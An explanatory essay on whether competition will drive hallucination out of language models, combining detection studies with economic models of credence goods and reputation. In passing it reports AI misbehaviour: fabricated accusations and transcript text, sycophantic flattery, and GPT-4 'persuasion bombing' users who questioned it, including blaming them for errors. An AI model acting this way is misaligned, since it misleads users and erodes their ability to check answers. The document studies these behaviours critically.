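# Will market competition eliminate hallucination from language models if users cannot detect it?

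## Hallucination and the argument that competition will remove it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns learned from a vast amount of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots run on such models, and people ask them for facts, legal drafts, computer code and medical advice. Some of their answers are false but sound as confident as the true ones. These false answers are commonly called hallucinations.

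Competition between the companies that sell language models may not eliminate hallucination, because customers may not know which answers are wrong. The argument that it will is that nobody wants to pay for wrong answers, so customers will move to whichever company's model gives fewer of them, and the other companies will have to catch up. But a wrong answer can be much harder to notice than a car that won't start, and a student who gets the wrong year for a treaty may believe it for life.

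Whether the argument succeeds also depends on whether it claims that competition will reduce hallucination, reduce it enough for people to rely on the answers, or eliminate it. An argument can give good reason to expect a reduction without coming close to showing that hallucination will be eliminated.

### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". For example, the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates.

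For a statement to count, it has to be false and the model has to present it as true. A model that lacks the answer can do other things. It can abstain, which means replying "I don't know" or something to that effect and offering no guess. Or it can guess and flag the guess: "possibly 1971, but I'm not certain". If the right year was 1973, the flagged answer is wrong, but it isn't a hallucination, because the reader has had fair warning and can go and check. (A test that sorts replies into right, wrong and unanswered has nowhere to put an answer like that, which is a weakness of such tests.)

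The programmer Simon Willison endorses a complaint that people now apply "hallucination" to any mistake, when it used to mean things a model made up with no basis in any source. In the narrow sense, a chatbot that correctly summarises a web page full of misinformation hasn't hallucinated. The distinction matters to engineers because inventing a false claim and repeating one from a source need different fixes. But the broad sense is more useful for an argument about what customers will do, because either fault leaves them believing something false.

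### Three measures that disagree

Suppose two models each take a 100-question test. A bold model gets 68 right and 22 wrong and leaves 10 unanswered. A cautious model gets 50 right and 2 wrong and leaves 48 unanswered.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and it is higher for the bold model, at 68% compared with 50%. The error rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, and it is lower for the cautious model, at 2% compared with 22%. The most useful definition of the hallucination rate here is wrong answers as a share of the questions *not answered correctly*. This rate is 69% for the bold model (22 out of 32) and 4% for the cautious model (2 out of 50).

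The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it can be misleading on its own. A model that gives 98 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and never abstains, has a hallucination rate of 100%, but its users see the same number of false answers as the cautious model's users.

Among real models, too, the more accurate one can hallucinate more. OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, but its error rate is nearly three times as high because it hardly ever abstains. OpenAI calls the error rate the "rate of hallucination". By that measure o4-mini scores 75%, but by the definition above it scores 99%, so comparing published figures can be misleading.

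| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model (invented) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Cautious model (invented) | 50 | 2 | 48 | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24% | 75% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22% | 26% | 33% |

Which of the two invented models a customer should prefer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*c*, the bold model is worth 68 − 22*c* and the cautious one 50 − 2*c*. They are worth the same when *c* is 0.9, and the cautious model is better when *c* is higher. Someone settling a bet in a pub loses little from a wrong answer and should take the bold model. Someone asking about a drug dose should take the cautious one, since a wrong dose can do far more harm than a right one does good. OpenAI's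 position is that errors are worse than abstentions. That seems right for most serious uses, although the arithmetic doesn't show that it holds for every customer.

### What a buyer can judge

That calculation assumes that the customer can count the wrong answers. Economists classify goods by how well buyers can judge their quality. With a *search good*, such as a coat that can be tried on in the shop, the buyer can judge quality before paying. With an *experience good*, such as a restaurant meal, the buyer learns the quality by using it. With a *credence good*, the buyer can't judge the quality even after using it. Car repair is the usual example. The customer pays for a new part and the car runs, but the customer still doesn't know whether the old part needed replacing. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence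 goods in 1973.

A chatbot has search, experience and credence qualities. Its price, speed and tone are search qualities, because users can judge them in a few minutes with a free version. Code is mostly an experience good, because the programmer can run it and see whether it works, though some code runs and produces a wrong total without an error message. A recipe is also an experience good. An explanation of a symptom is a credence good for most people who ask for one, and so is a summary of a long report for a user who requested it to avoid reading the report.

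The classification depends on the user as well as the use. A citation to a court case is an experience good for a lawyer who looks it up, but a credence good for a client who wouldn't know where to look. How much chatbot use involves credence goods is unclear. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews cites an internal OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use was asking for something, rather than producing writing or getting a task done. Most of the credence goods are probably in that half, though it surely also includes many questions whose answers people can check.

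### The optimistic argument

Spelled out, the case for competition needs five premises:

1. Models differ in how often they hallucinate.
2. Users notice.
3. Users choose their model accordingly.
4. The lost revenue reaches the developer of the worse model.
5. The developer can fix the fault.

If all five premises hold, competition pushes hallucination down. Premise 1 looks safe, given that two models from a single company had error rates of 75% and 26% on the same test. Premise 5 also looks fairly safe, as long as "fix" means "improve". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #133*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that "we can greatly reduce hallucinations if we care enough", and OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Premise 4 is a little less certain than it sounds, because losing customers only helps if the developer works out why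 they left, and a cancelled subscription doesn't show the reason.

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, gives one of the best recent statements of the optimistic view in his essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". He published it in his newsletter, Conspicuous Cognition, on 3 March 2026 (date from Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). The essay covers much more than hallucination. Williams thinks that social media shifted influence from experts to the general public, prejudices included, and that language models are shifting it back. Part of his reasoning is financial. In a passage quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), he describes the companies' goal as "reaping huge profits by putting 'expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands'", and says that this goal conflicts with building systems that deliver partisan or misinformative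 content. He adds that a company whose product gives out dangerous or demonstrably false information runs reputational and legal risks.

Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative", according to the news site Hvylya, which also reports that what persuaded him most was his own extensive use of the models, compared with other sources of information. In a live interview with Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, he stressed how little anyone can be confident about in this area. Personal experience is awkward evidence here, because a user's impression of how often a chatbot is wrong can only include the errors the user caught. Williams is well placed to catch errors in philosophy, but perhaps less so in tax law. He also compares chatbots with social media, and a chatbot could be much better than a social media feed while still hallucinating every day. If he is right, the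 profit motive favours accuracy to some degree, but he hasn't argued that it eliminates falsehood.

*Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025) gives a much shorter version of the argument, observing that "fixing hallucinations would be quite lucrative" and that many people are working on it. It appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. The supplement argues that hallucination is a serious handicap because ambitious work, such as building a moon rocket, takes long chains of reasoning with very few mistakes. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps, the chance of making none is only 37%.

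The supplement does not conclude that competition will remove hallucination. The large rewards for a fix might mean that somebody will find one before long. But those rewards had already existed for a few years when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in mid-2025, so the fault's persistence might instead mean that it is unusually hard to fix. This casts doubt on premise 5. Premise 2 is also open to doubt, because a fix is lucrative only if buyers can tell that they have got one, as they can with rockets. The "lucrative" remark is therefore most convincing for work that ends in something that either functions or doesn't, and least convincing for the treaty date.

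### The counterargument

The pessimist accepts premise 1 and denies premise 2. Models do differ, but users mostly can't tell.

In the podcast episode *The Great A.I. Hallucination*, the reporter Will Oremus told Marsh and Pareene about an early case in which a user caught a ChatGPT hallucination. A law professor named Volokh, who was researching AI, asked ChatGPT for a list of lawyers who had sexually harassed someone, and it gave him names with citations. The list included Jonathan Turley, a prominent lawyer, and cited a Washington Post story. Volokh knew of Turley and thought it odd that he had never heard of the scandal, so he looked for the story and found that it didn't exist. ChatGPT had made up the whole thing. If Volokh had not known of Turley, or had not checked the respectable-looking citation, the false accusation would have stood. One anecdote can't establish how often users miss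 errors, especially when it is about an error that somebody noticed.

If premise 2 fails, the later premises are affected too, including premise 3. Suppose users catch one false answer in ten (an invented figure). They then catch about 2 of the bold model's 22 wrong answers and take the other 20 as right. To them, the bold model seems to give 88 good answers, 2 bad ones and 10 refusals, while the cautious model seems to give 52 good answers, 48 refusals and almost no errors. Under the earlier scoring, the cautious model now looks better only to a user who considers a wrong answer more than 18 times as bad as a right answer is good. When users noticed every error, that threshold was 0.9. So users may choose carefully and still pick the model that misleads them more. Because they see every abstention but miss many errors, the missing information biases their choice toward the bold model as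 well as making it less reliable.

A user who catches only one error in ten could correct for the rest by assuming there are nine more for every one they catch. But they would need to know what fraction of errors they catch, and a user who knew that would hardly need the correction.

Premise 4 then holds, but in a way that works against accuracy, because the revenue that reaches developers rewards the model that answers more. As for premise 5, the developer may know how to make the model abstain more often, and may also know that customers would consider it a worse product. An op-ed in the Miami Herald goes further, arguing that a chatbot built for engagement that also carries advertising stands to gain from flattering its users. If so, commercial pressure would work against accuracy even in some cases where users could have spotted the error had they wanted to.

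The counterargument applies to only part of Williams's case. His point about expert-level intelligence depends on ordinary customers recognising expertise, but his point about reputational and legal risk requires only that somebody notices a fault, as Volokh did, and makes a fuss. Matthews offers some support for this second point. He describes language models as centralised systems that behave in basically the same way for everyone until a user gives them context, so a fault that one person finds is likely to affect others too. He also thinks the prospect of paying huge sums to people harmed by sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user, in the worst cases to the point of endorsing delusions) is pushing companies to train it away, though he says he doesn't know this. Business buyers and independent testers could also notice faults that individual users miss. Denying premise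 2 is therefore a serious objection to the argument from ordinary customers' choices, but it gives weaker support to the idea that all commercial pressure is useless.

### Reducing it and eliminating it

Even if users noticed every error, competition would not necessarily eliminate hallucination. Any customer who loses less from a wrong answer than 0.9 of what they gain from a right one would knowingly buy the bold model. Competition tends to give customers the mix they will pay for, and for these customers that mix includes guesses.

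There is a mix of wrong answers and abstentions to choose because accuracy has a ceiling. OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100% on real-world questions, whatever the size of the model, because some of them are unanswerable. A model must either abstain on the questions it can't answer correctly or get them wrong. Zero hallucination is possible in principle, and a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would achieve it today, but a useful model can achieve it only by abstaining wherever it would otherwise be wrong. If it can't identify those questions exactly, it has to give up some right answers too. In the invented test, the cautious model has 20 fewer wrong answers than the bold one, but also 18 fewer right ones.

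If users notice only some errors, competitive pressure also weakens as models improve. A user who catches one false answer in ten will notice an error about once every 45 questions if the model's error rate is 22%. At an error rate of 2%, that falls to once every 500 questions, and at 0.1% to once every 10,000, which for many people is years of use. Long before that point, customers would have stopped choosing between models based on the errors they notice. Whether the remaining errors were few enough would depend on the use, since an error rate of 0.1% would be excellent for trivia but alarming for drug doses.

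## How often users notice a false answer

The detection probability is the chance that a user who gets a false answer finds out that it is false. Nobody seems to have measured it for everyday chatbot use. Measuring it would be hard because researchers would need to identify false answers that users had missed. The available evidence comes from experiments in which researchers show people answers already known to be right or wrong, and from surveys and logs of how often people check answers.

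### Suspicion, checking and blame

A false answer usually counts against a model only if the user suspects it, checks it and then holds the model responsible, so the probabilities of these steps multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a user suspects 30% of false answers and checks half of those, and that a check exposes the error four times out of five. The detection probability is then 12%. If the user blames the model for three out of four of the errors found, only 9% of its false answers count against it with that user. Some errors are found without all of these steps. Some users check every answer whether or not they suspect it, and a traveller who turns up for a train that doesn't exist discovers the error without checking.

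Users tend to become suspicious when an answer contradicts something they already know. Most of the ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell whether an answer was accurate, especially on a familiar subject. One judged by whether the answer had "a weird way to say it". Neither prior knowledge nor odd phrasing is much help with a well-written answer on an unfamiliar subject, which is often what people want from a chatbot. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone make hallucinations credible, but calls this speculative and asks for tests.

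Checking takes time, which is often what the user hoped to save. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes one American as saying, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

Even a user who finds a mistake may not blame the model. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a study of a company's human resources tool, reports that employees who got a poor answer most often rephrased the question. Some of them may have blamed their own wording. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes work by Massenon and colleagues, who found that novices often took nonsensical output as a sign of independent behaviour instead of a mistake. Some people don't even know that AI was involved. Shao cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realised it, though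 "AI features" covers far more than language models.

### When errors come to light

Users notice some errors at once, such as code that won't run or a link that leads nowhere, but notice others only later. A user who gets the wrong deadline for a tax form finds out when the tax office sends a penalty, and by then may not remember where the date came from. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares (discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family), and the customer found out when the airline refused the refund.

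Other errors, such as an unenforceable contract clause, are found only if an expert looks. OpenAI's speech-to-text system, Whisper, has fabricated passages in transcripts of medical conversations. A reader who wasn't in the room would need the recording or considerable medical knowledge to find them. Users never notice many errors. The student with the wrong treaty date, for example, won't learn of the mistake unless an examiner asks about it.

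Noticing an error doesn't undo its effects. If a false answer leads to a tax penalty, the user will notice the penalty but still has to pay it. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a framework for predicting the harms of an AI product before anyone builds it, therefore rates how easy an error is to detect separately from how much effort it takes to correct.

Experiments mostly test whether people notice an error while reading it. They can understate detection because they don't count errors that people would have discovered a month later. They can also overstate detection because they ask people to judge accuracy, which few people do as deliberately at home. For questions whose answers are never tested by events, only the bias toward overstating detection applies.

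### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well ordinary people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of 301 native English speakers in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions covering a wide range of difficulty, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

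The researchers scored participants by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer from the model higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence, a probability that users don't normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same task. Much of the information in that probability about the models' errors therefore didn't reach participants.

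The probability that a user detects a false answer depends partly on how doubtful they must be before acting, which an AUC doesn't measure. It can be roughly estimated by assuming that the ratings for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and that the user doubts one right answer in ten. That user would doubt about 17% of wrong answers with an AUC of 0.59 and about 41% with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 10% by blind guessing. The user would still have to check the answers they doubted.

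In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted answers with long explanations more, but were no better at telling which were right. Across the three models, the AUC was slightly lower with long explanations (0.54) than when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was (0.57). "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. The AUC improved when the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so people can use a warning if it is informative.

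The participants had little besides the text to judge by, since they mostly lacked specialist knowledge and the researchers told those in the trivia group not to look anything up. In the multiple-choice groups, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, less often than the model, which was right on 39% of those questions.

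GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are old models, and newer ones might make different mistakes. For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) used answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They instructed the models to write a true and a false answer, similar in form, to general questions about health, law, finance and other subjects. In February 2026 they showed the questions to 599 American adults, each of whom saw either the true or the false answer to a question, or in some groups sometimes a refusal. Participants rated accuracy from 1 to 5, and false answers scored only about 0.8 points lower than true ones. Since the overall average was 3.5 and participants saw equal numbers of each, the true answers must have averaged about 3.9 and the false ones about 3.1, still slightly above the middle of the scale. Participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty saw less difference.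 Falsehoods written on request may be easier or harder to spot than a model's ordinary errors, but the result is much like the older one, in that people notice some difference but not enough to rely on.

Small errors are even harder to notice. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants rated answers with minor hallucinations as more accurate than answers with major ones, and felt less sure of their ratings. People also don't seem to have much of an unconscious reaction to missed errors that they could learn to notice. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) used scalp electrodes to record participants' brain activity. The recordings helped predict whether a text contained hallucinations, but worked less well when the participant had missed them.

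Experts do better, at least within their field. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The AUC was 0.77, far above the lay figure, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. But experts detected only 29% of the planted errors when the rating was 2 points off, 41% at 3 points and 55% at 4 points. They didn't always act on the errors they detected. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one.

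An expert can also share the model's mistake. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader of a medical case adds safety only when the two readers don't both fail. A doctor who would have made the same wrong diagnosis as the model therefore won't catch the error.

### Challenging the model's answer

A user who doubts an answer may ask the chatbot whether it is sure. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study by Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues of professionals who did something similar. The professionals, from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group, used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and classified the model's replies.

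When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and analysis to support it. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. Some replies blamed the user, as in "it seems you did not provide any financial data", which makes it harder to tell where an error came from as well as to check the answer. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

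The study describes how a model responds to doubt, and Walsh doesn't say how many errors the consultants caught. Accounts of the study's size also differ. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants. The 72 may be the ones who challenged the model, but that is a guess. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model was OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, a model defending its recommendation wasn't necessarily defending an error. That seems a fair objection to the strongest reading of the study.

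Other chatbots do the opposite and give in when a user objects. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes the familiar reply in which a chatbot agrees that it was wrong and then makes another error. Users can't learn whether an answer was false by challenging a model that always gives in or one that never does, so they need a source outside the conversation.

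### What people say about checking, and what they do

In surveys, most people say they check AI answers. Kelley's team surveyed 1,503 people in May 2025. The team came from Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, an American non-profit that makes public service advertising. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people's agreement that they often double-check was 3.41 out of 5. Students sound more diligent. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% endorsed verifying what the AI produced, though fewer reported getting better at judging its accuracy.

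Users appear less careful when surveys ask about specific habits. In the human resources study, 52% of employees said they never or rarely clicked the sources under an AI answer. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of false references in academic papers, reports that 41.3% of surveyed researchers who used AI encountered hallucinated citations "often" or "very often". But 80% of the 30 peer reviewers surveyed had never suspected one in a paper they reviewed.

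Fewer studies record what users do. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers, while software logged how they used the cited sources. ChatGPT's sources got the most attention, with a click rate of only about 12% and a rate of about 22% for hovering the mouse over a source to see a preview. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate, but they mostly did not open or preview the sources even though they had been explicitly told to judge accuracy.

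The surveys and click logs contradict each other less than they seem to, because people who check only occasionally can still tell a survey that they check. If three-quarters of users each check one answer in ten, 75% can truthfully say that they sometimes check, while 92.5% of answers go unchecked. People also check in ways that a click log misses, such as searching the web separately or comparing the answer with what they know. But some people probably exaggerate how often they check, because checking sounds responsible. Measuring how much of the gap is due to exaggeration would require logs and survey answers from the same people.

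### Whether people check less as errors become rarer

Suppose a model's error rate falls from 4% to 2%, but its users become less careful and their chance of detecting an error falls from 50% to 10%. In every 100 answers, they used to notice 2 errors and miss 2. Now they notice 0.2 and miss 1.8. The model makes half as many errors and appears to make a tenth as many, but its users miss almost as many as before.

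Psychologists have long studied this kind of relaxation, which they call automation complacency. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed both complacency and automation bias, the habit of adopting a machine's advice without checking it independently, to how people divide their attention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error, following wrong advice and missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. It also cites a review of clinical software in which people made errors by following wrong advice.

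The evidence for chatbots is weaker. Axios says only that people "might" stop fact-checking if AI becomes accurate enough. Some of Kelley's respondents said that this had happened to them. They checked at first, found the answers reliable and grew more trusting. But the researchers don't report how many said so, and others had become less trusting after finding errors. A proper test would give different groups chatbots with different error rates, plant the same falsehoods in each, and compare how many each group caught. Neither Steyvers's team nor Nahar's did this. The models in both sets of experiments were wrong much more often than people would expect in ordinary use, so if complacency is real, people probably catch a smaller share of false answers at home than the experiments suggest. There is good evidence that people over-rely on chatbots, but the plausible idea that they do so more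 as chatbots improve hasn't been shown.

Even attentive users could sensibly check fewer answers as models improve. If a check takes one minute and always exposes an error, then at an error rate of 22% it is worth doing when a missed error would waste more than about four and a half minutes of the user's time. At 2% the threshold is 50 minutes, and at 0.1% it is nearly 17 hours. Incentives also matter: Axios mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers, in which the main reason for not validating AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

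### Learning where models fail

The best counterargument is that users can learn which answers are risky and concentrate on checking those. If a tenth of a model's answers contain half of its errors, a user who checks only that tenth will catch half the errors, so a low overall rate of checking would make users seem much worse at catching errors than they are.

Some people do learn this way. After getting fabricated references, one student in the study of AI skills began asking the chatbot for a link to each paper and checking that the paper existed. A respondent in Kelley's survey had also received references to things that didn't exist and now checks every time. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 38.9% said a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. Such checks may not raise the share of errors people notice, but should reduce the harm from the ones they miss.

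Users can learn only from the errors they find. A search exposes a fabricated reference within a minute, but someone who never opens a real paper won't learn that the model gave a subtly wrong account of its findings. Kelley's team raises a related worry about the 11% who said they check results that look suspicious, since errors that don't look suspicious will pass. The AUC results imply that a lay user who checks whatever feels doubtful would be only a little better off than one who checks at random. Checking by type of question, such as every reference or every dose, is more promising because it relies less on that feeling.

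Experience might still improve people's judgement over months, which short experiments can't show. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices spent about 15 minutes with each of two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. Many at first said they hadn't noticed any differences, but could name some when the researchers pressed them. The researchers acknowledge that more people might have been able to tell the two apart with more time.

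## What happens to quality when buyers see only some of the errors

People who pay for chatbot answers would object to a false one, but they often don't find out that they got one. Economists studied markets like this for decades before chatbots existed. They worked out how hidden quality can ruin a market, and how sellers' fear of losing future sales can save it. That fear depends on customers finding out when they got something bad, so it weakens as they become less likely to notice.

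### Lemons and credence qualities

In 1970 George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain this problem. The owner knows whether a car is a "lemon", American slang for a bad car, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

The same could happen to research services. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful service costs 6 to provide and is worth 10 to a client, while a careless one costs 2 and is worth 3. Clients can't tell them apart but know how common each is. If half the services are careful, a client will pay up to 6.50, and the careful ones can stay in business. If only 40% are careful, a client will pay at most 5.80, which doesn't cover their costs. They close, clients realise that only careless services are left, and the price falls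 to 3 or less. When good sellers leave, the price falls and more of them leave, which Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) call a "death spiral" in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*.

Unlike sellers of used cars, chatbot makers choose the quality of what they sell. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argue that we should therefore expect makers to invest too little in reliability, rather than withdraw good products that already exist. Akerlof's used-car buyers also know the average quality and pay accordingly, whereas chatbot users who miss most errors may think the average is better than it is, in which case the price needn't fall at all. Such a market could grow quickly while selling poor answers, so booming sales aren't evidence that buyers' inability to see quality is harmless.

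Someone who buys a defective car usually finds out within months, but a buyer may never find out about defects in the credence qualities that Darby and Karni described in 1973. The probability of detection is close to 1 for an experience quality and close to 0 for a pure credence quality, and chatbot answers are spread between the two.

### Repeat customers

A seller who expects customers to come back risks losing future sales by cheating them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this risk is enough to sustain quality without courts. They assumed that managers care only about money, that buyers know which firm made what, and that buyers tell one another everything at no cost. In their model, if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period, and the firm never again sells anything whose quality buyers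 can't check in advance.

Even under these generous assumptions, quality can fall to the minimum. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of honest production, an honest firm makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing by losing customers and does better to cheat once and leave the market. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality. No firm then supplies the better product, even though customers would pay enough to cover its cost if they could trust they were getting it.

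The market can sustain quality if the price is above cost. A firm that cheats profits for one period but gives up the premium it would have earned for as long as it stayed honest. At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent yearly income is worth about 20 times the yearly payment, so a high enough premium will keep firms honest unless cheating lets them expand their sales enormously. Klein and Leffler credit the basic idea to Adam Smith, who noticed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metal.

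Fierce competition may fail to cure hallucination, because rivals that cut prices until nobody makes a profit on an answer also remove the reason to be careful with it. Klein and Leffler describe one way competition and quality can coexist. Firms can compete for the price premium by spending on things they can't resell, such as advertising a brand, and a firm that cheats on quality loses the value of that spending. An AI developer that has spent heavily on its name therefore has something to lose even if its current profits are thin.

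Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar result and treats the premium partly as repayment for the cost of building a reputation. In Shapiro's account, sellers are tempted to lower quality and take short-run gains "before buyers catch on", which assumes that buyers do catch on. Klein and Leffler say in a footnote that the premium must be higher if buyers communicate imperfectly, if they forget, or if new and ignorant buyers keep arriving. They add that large firms are easier to discipline, because a buyer's friends and family are more likely to have bought from the same one. By that reasoning, chatbot companies should be easier to discipline, since a handful of them supply most chatbots.

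### How much profit keeps a seller careful

The footnote doesn't quantify the higher premium, but we can calculate it with a simple version of the theory. Suppose a customer buys one answer per period at price p. A careful answer costs the seller c_H and is false with probability h_H. A careless answer costs less, c_L, but is false with a higher probability, h_L. The customer notices a false answer with probability d, and leaves for good after noticing one. The seller values a sale next period at δ times a sale now, where the discount factor δ is a little below 1.

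A careful seller earns p − c_H on each answer and loses the customer with probability d·h_H. The customer is therefore worth V = (p − c_H) / (1 − δ(1 − d·h_H)) to the seller.

Being careless on one answer saves c_H − c_L. It also raises the chance of losing the customer by d·(h_L − h_H), and a customer lost from the next period on costs δV. Care pays if the saving is no larger than the expected loss, which means that c_H − c_L must be at most δ·d·(h_L − h_H)·V. Replacing V with its value gives the smallest profit margin that keeps the seller careful:

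p − c_H ≥ (c_H − c_L)(1 − δ(1 − d·h_H)) / (δ·d·(h_L − h_H))

In a hypothetical example, care adds 1 to the cost of an answer and cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, and δ is 0.95. The table shows the margin for three detection probabilities. The last column shows how much harm a false answer must do before the careful seller's higher price is worth paying, compared with buying from a careless seller at cost.

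| Detection probability | What the customer must be worth to the seller | Margin needed per answer | Harm per false answer that justifies the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.91 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 132 | 6.8 | 98 |
| 0.01 | 1,316 | 66 | 838 |

If care costs one cent per answer and customers notice every error, a profit of about a cent per answer is enough to keep the seller careful. If they notice one error in a hundred, the required profit rises to 66 cents. Care is then worth paying for only if a false answer would cost the buyer more than $8.38. Many people with less at stake would gain from care at its cost of one cent, but they can't get it at that price from a seller they have reason to trust.

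These margins depend heavily on δ. At δ = 0.95, the seller expects roughly 20 more answers' worth of business from the customer. Some people ask a chatbot thousands of questions a year, so δ can be much higher for them. At δ = 0.999, the margin needed at a detection probability of 0.01 drops from 66 to 1.5. Frequent use can therefore make up for a low chance of detecting each error, provided that the customer would otherwise have stayed. δ is lower when customers expect to switch to a newer chatbot soon.

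Some of the other assumptions make the seller's position look safer than it is. One is that customers who notice an error tell no one, but they may warn others. If each customer who leaves persuades nine others to leave, a detection probability of 0.1 has the same effect as a probability of 1. Warnings about chatbots are useful because one person's bad answer is evidence of what other users of the same model will get.

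On the other hand, the calculation assumes that customers leave after noticing one error, whereas most real users put up with several or blame their own question. If only half of those who notice an error leave, d is effectively halved. Developers also choose how careful to be for a whole model, not for each answer. The exact margins are therefore only illustrative. The required value of a customer is a more robust result because it rises tenfold whenever detection falls tenfold, whatever δ is.

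Falling error rates have the same effect as falling detection, because the formula multiplies the error rates by d. Suppose the error rates of careful and careless answers both fall tenfold, to 0.2% and 1%, while the last round of care still costs 1. Even if customers notice every error, the margin needed is then 6.8, the same as when they noticed one error in ten at the old rates. So a company may fix a bad chatbot for fear of losing customers, but that fear may be too weak to make it remove the few errors that remain once the chatbot is good.

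### Winning by keeping customers longer

Careful sellers might do better than careless ones even if nobody is motivated by fear. Rogerson (1980), in *Reputation and product quality*, allowed for consumers who misjudge a product even after using it, and looked for what would still produce a reputation effect. One cause is that better sellers lose fewer customers to disappointment.

With the error rates above and a detection probability of 0.1, a customer who leaves only over noticed errors stays for an average of 500 answers with the careful seller and 100 with the careless one. At a detection probability of 0.01, the averages are 5,000 and 1,000, so the ratio is still five to one. If both sellers attract equal numbers of new customers, the careful one ends up five times as large however rarely customers notice errors, though it takes longer when they notice fewer.

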